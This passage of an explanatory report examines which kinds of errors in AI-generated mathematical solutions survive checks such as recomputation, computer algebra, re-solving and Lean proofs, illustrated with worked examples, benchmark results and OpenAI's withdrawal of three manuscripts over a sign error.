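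Doubling the token limit for the first attempt, with no check afterwards, gave 76.0% accuracy and used 28% fewer tokens than selective checking. Many of the original attempts had run out of tokens, so much of the apparent benefit of checking came from finishing them. On grade-school problems where the first attempt had finished, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. Dip and colleagues therefore recommend giving the solver enough tokens before spending any on checks. That advice suits someone who wants more right answers, but someone who already has a finished solution and needs to know whether to trust it still has to run the check.

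## Errors that survive recomputation

A critic that recomputes a line usually takes the formula or some of the numbers from the solution. If one of them is wrong, the critic's result will be wrong in the same way as the solution's. The errors that survive therefore depend on what the critic assumes is correct.

### Wrong formulas

A car travels 60 km at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. A solver asked for its average speed writes (30 + 60) ÷ 2 = 45 km/h. A critic that evaluates the same expression with a program gets 45.0 and accepts the line. But the car took two hours out and one hour back, so it covered 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. A critic that solves the problem again will find the error if it divides total distance by total time. But averaging the two speeds is an easy mistake, so the critic may make it too.

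A subtler error is to use a formula that is correct in general but doesn't apply to the problem. Zhang and colleagues included this situation in part of PHYRD, their set of research-level physics problems. They took results from published papers, changed one of the conditions, and asked models to work out what still held. One problem concerns a 4 × 4 matrix whose four eigenvalues form two pairs. When one pair merges by itself, a matrix associated with that pair stays finite. In the modified problem, both pairs merge at the same point, and this matrix grows without limit because its formula divides by a measure of the gap between the pairs. A solver that carries over the result for a single pair could do all of its algebra correctly, so checking each line with SymPy would not catch the error.

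### Wrong quantities

Suppose a company orders 1,250 parts at £0.36 each. The solver miscopies the quantity as 1,520 and gets a total of £547.20. If the critic copies the solver's line into Python, it runs `1520 * 0.36` and gets the same total. The critic would get the correct total, £450, if it took the operation from the solution but the numbers from the problem.

That precaution doesn't help when the solver misreads what a number refers to. Suppose a ticket costs £60 after a 20% rise, and the solver must find the original price. A solver who takes 20% of £60 gets £12 and answers £48. The 20% and the £60 are both copied correctly, but the 20% applies to the original price, which was £50. A second solver could misread the problem the same way, so a matching answer is less reassuring. The critic can instead test the answer against the problem. Raising £48 by 20% gives £57.60, not £60.

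### Inconsistent conventions

A solution about a ball thrown upwards at 20 m/s begins by taking up as positive, so the acceleration is −9.8 m/s². A few lines later it calculates the height after three seconds:

20 × 3 + ½ × 9.8 × 3² = 60 + 44.1 = 104.1 m

The arithmetic is correct, but under the solution's own convention the second term should be negative, which makes the height 15.9 m. A critic that enters only this line into Python will confirm the wrong height, 104.1 m. It would do better to define the acceleration once, as −9.8, and use that variable in every later check.

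Numbering causes similar trouble. If a sequence starts at a₀ = 3 and doubles each time, then aₙ = 3 × 2ⁿ. A solver asked for the tenth term may calculate a₁₀ = 3,072, but because the first term is a₀, the tenth is a₉ = 1,536. The critic's code can also miscount. In Python, `range(1, 10)` stops at 9, so a critic that uses it to add the whole numbers from 1 to 10 gets 45 instead of 55, the same wrong answer as a solver who left out the last number. Units can also change partway through a solution, and a unit conversion in the critic's code may introduce another error.

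### The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of an error of this type, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) describes. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

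*刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026), a report on OpenAI's withdrawal notes by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a more detailed account. The three withdrawn manuscripts all concern the Hodge conjecture, an open problem about which features of certain geometric spaces come from shapes defined by polynomial equations. A key argument in the first manuscript gave the sign of a type of geometric operation as +1, but under the manuscript's own convention it should have been −1.

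The argument depended on a classical theorem that applies only if a certain count is zero. With the correct sign, contributions that the argument needed to cancel don't, so the count isn't zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the construction built on it is unsupported. In a simplified example, +1 and −1 add up to 0, but if the first number should also be −1, the total is −2.

The other two manuscripts, both about geometric objects called K3 surfaces, used that construction. A critic that checked only one of them might have confirmed every calculation and missed the error, because the wrong sign was in a different manuscript. According to 机器之心, OpenAI stressed that it was withdrawing the proofs and that the theorems could still be true. The main result in the same group of manuscripts, a proof of the conjecture for spaces called CM abelian varieties, remained in place with only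 its citations updated.

It is unclear which checks, if any, the three manuscripts had been through. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions only one kind of check, the formalisation of many of the proofs in Lean. It doesn't mention whether a mathematician or a separate critic had read any of the manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes a warning from OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

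The three withdrawn manuscripts probably had no complete Lean proofs. 机器之心 compared the changes with the repository's catalogue and found that almost everything OpenAI had withdrawn or substantially revised lacked one. This doesn't quite establish that all three lacked one, but a complete formal proof of a manuscript's main theorem would have remained valid despite a sign error in the written version, so OpenAI would have had little reason to withdraw the manuscript. After the update, 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts (42%) had a formal proof of their main result.

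It is also unclear who found the error, or how. The first manuscript is dated 18 September, almost three weeks before its release, and OpenAI withdrew it a day after releasing it. That timing suggests that an outside reader found the error, but OpenAI's own checks could also have found it. 机器之心 noted on 8 October that the company hadn't said. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports a statement in which a spokesperson welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and said that OpenAI withdraws papers it can't repair. The statement is compatible with either explanation.

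Repeating the calculation would probably not have caught the error, because a critic that took the +1 from the manuscript would also have got zero. The critic would have had to work out the sign from the definition. A formal proof would have forced this step, because the author could not have applied the theorem in Lean without proving that the count was zero.

### Right answers from wrong steps

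Two slips can cancel. Suppose a solver has to calculate 5 − (−3)² and writes:

- (−3)² = −9
- 5 − (−9) = −4

Suppose a solution evaluates 5 − (−3)² by writing (−3)² = −9 and then 5 − (−9) = −4. Both lines are wrong, since the square is 9 and 5 − (−9) is 14. But the correct calculation is 5 − 9 = −4, so the final answer is right. A critic that recomputes each line will catch both errors, while one that solves the problem again and compares only the answers will accept the solution.

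Recomputing each line can miss an invalid method that happens to give a correct result. For example, a solver might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The result is correct, so Python, SymPy and a second solver will all confirm it. But crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, although 13/34 is about 0.38. A critic can expose the method by trying it on other numbers, but it must first detect that the solver used it.

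This error doesn't matter to someone who needs only the value of 16/64. It matters more in a proof, where the reasoning is the result, or in a method that someone plans to reuse. Pandit and colleagues take it as established that models can reach correct final answers through incorrect reasoning. They also point out that PRMs often learn whether a step could lead to a correct answer rather than whether the step is correct.

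A model can also get a right answer from memory. One PHYRD problem is to derive a published theorem about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. A model that has seen the theorem could write down the final formula without being able to derive it, and a second model that had memorized the same formula would agree. Zhang and colleagues therefore also grade the intermediate steps. They found that 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 wrong answers to questions of this kind were incomplete or unsupported, including results stated without the required derivation. For GLM-5.2, 29 of 47 wrong answers were due to calculation errors, such as wrong signs and coefficients. Recomputation would therefore help much more with GLM-5.2's solutions than with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

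### Claims tested on too few cases

A solver claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. A critic writes a program that tests n from 0 to 39, and all 40 results are prime. The program works correctly but stops one value too soon, because at n = 40 the expression equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. AGPV made the same mistake when it tested a list of remainders only up to n = 50. A larger range would have exposed both errors, but successful tests don't by themselves prove a claim about infinitely many numbers. Substitution can also fail to reveal that a set of roots is incomplete, because it tests only the roots the solver found.

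One of the 14 manuscripts that OpenAI revised in October also made a side claim that turned out to be false in general. The claim was stronger than the manuscript's main result, which proves a conjecture by the mathematician Simon Donaldson. The main result had a Lean proof, and OpenAI didn't change it. According to 机器之心, the revised version limits the side claim to particular cases and adds a counterexample to the general version. The Lean proof can't have covered the false claim, so someone who relies on a formal proof needs to check which of a paper's statements it covers.

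### How often errors survive

The evidence doesn't give a survival rate for each type of error, but some results show how often approved answers are wrong overall. When every claim had passed by the end of AGPV's checks, about 30% of the answers (176 of 592) were still wrong. The figure was only about 4% for answers that GPT-4 marked as true after checking them with code in 2023, but a smaller share of its answers was wrong to begin with. A critic's approval is less reliable when a larger share of the solutions it receives is wrong.

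PHYRD shows more clearly which errors remain after models use tools. The table counts wrong answers to individual parts of the modified problems across the 209 pairs of responses that Zhang and colleagues could compare.

| Main type of error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Incomplete or unsupported | 74 | 50 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 |
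| Total | 295 | 208 |

With tools, calculation errors fell from 42% of all errors to 32%. The drop was especially clear for Qwen3.7-Max, whose calculation errors fell from 50 to 16 while its conceptual errors fell only from 26 to 24. GLM-5.2 still made 27 calculation errors, so a model with symbolic software may not use it on every line that needs it. These models were solving problems rather than criticising solutions, so the results measure which kinds of errors remain in tool-assisted work, but not how many a critic would miss.

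Errors can be hard to find because the rest of the work is sound. On the PHYRD problems that ask for published results, five models gave 133 responses that were not fully correct, and 78 of these failed on only one part. In Hard2Verify, more than half of the steps written by Claude Sonnet 4 were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong steps. Errors there tended to appear in the middle of a solution, after a few correct steps.

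OpenAI's release gives a rough lower limit on the error rate in research mathematics. The company withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14, one of them only to remove an outdated citation. That leaves 16 of 722, or about 2%, with a problem in the proof, the claims or the explanation of the assumptions. If nearly all of those 16 were among the roughly 420 manuscripts without a formal proof of their main result, the rate in that group was close to 4%. Some of the revisions may have been minor, but the count includes only problems found within about a day, and most of the manuscripts are hard to read.

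### Which checks catch which errors

The table below compares five kinds of check, assuming that the critic examines the faulty line and that the critic's software works. The code and computer algebra checks use the solution's own formulas and numbers. Re-solving covers the whole problem rather than a single step. The proof checker checks a step-by-step Lean translation of the solution.

Re-reading can catch any of these errors, but not reliably. It works best when the error leaves a visible mismatch, such as 1,520 in the solution where the problem has 1,250.

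Code and computer algebra catch false equations, including both lines of the calculation in which two slips cancelled. They miss the wrong average speed and the wrong number of parts because they reuse the solver's formula and numbers, and they miss the crossed-out sixes because the equation is true. Computer algebra has an advantage when the sign convention changes between lines. It can start from an acceleration of −9.8, derive the formula for the height and compare it with the solver's, whereas code that evaluates one line at a time uses whatever sign that line has. Code can find a counterexample to a general claim if one falls within the range it tests. Computer algebra can prove some claims for all values, such as polynomial identities, but it can't prove that a formula always gives primes.

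Re-solving a problem checks only the final answer, so it misses every error that leaves the answer unchanged. It can catch any error that changes the answer, unless the second solver makes the same mistake. It is also less useful for general claims, because two solvers may test the same small cases and trust the same pattern.

A proof checker rejects false equations and doesn't accept a few examples as proof of a general claim, but errors in the translation can get past it. If the translator defines average speed as the mean of the two speeds, or copies 1,520 into the formal statement, the wrong answer can pass. Unit errors can also pass, because Lean doesn't track units if the translator enters quantities as plain numbers. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns about `sorry`, which Lean users write in place of a missing proof. If one remains in an intermediate result,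 everything that depends on it can still pass, so the table assumes that no `sorry` remains.

Translating a solution into Lean may also hide a bad reason. Lean has no rule for crossing out matching digits, so a faithful translation of that step would fail. But a translator might instead use a command that proves 16/64 = 1/4 by ordinary arithmetic. The formal proof would then be valid, and the mistake in the original solution would go unreported.

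| Error | Re-reading | Code | Computer algebra | Re-solving | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation error | Sometimes caught | Caught | Caught | Sometimes caught | Caught |
| Wrong formula, calculated correctly | Sometimes caught | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
| Misread or miscopied quantity | Sometimes caught | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
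| Inconsistent sign, unit or numbering | Sometimes caught | Missed | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
| Two slips that cancel | Sometimes caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong reason for a true result | Sometimes caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught |
| False general claim that holds in the tested cases | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Caught |
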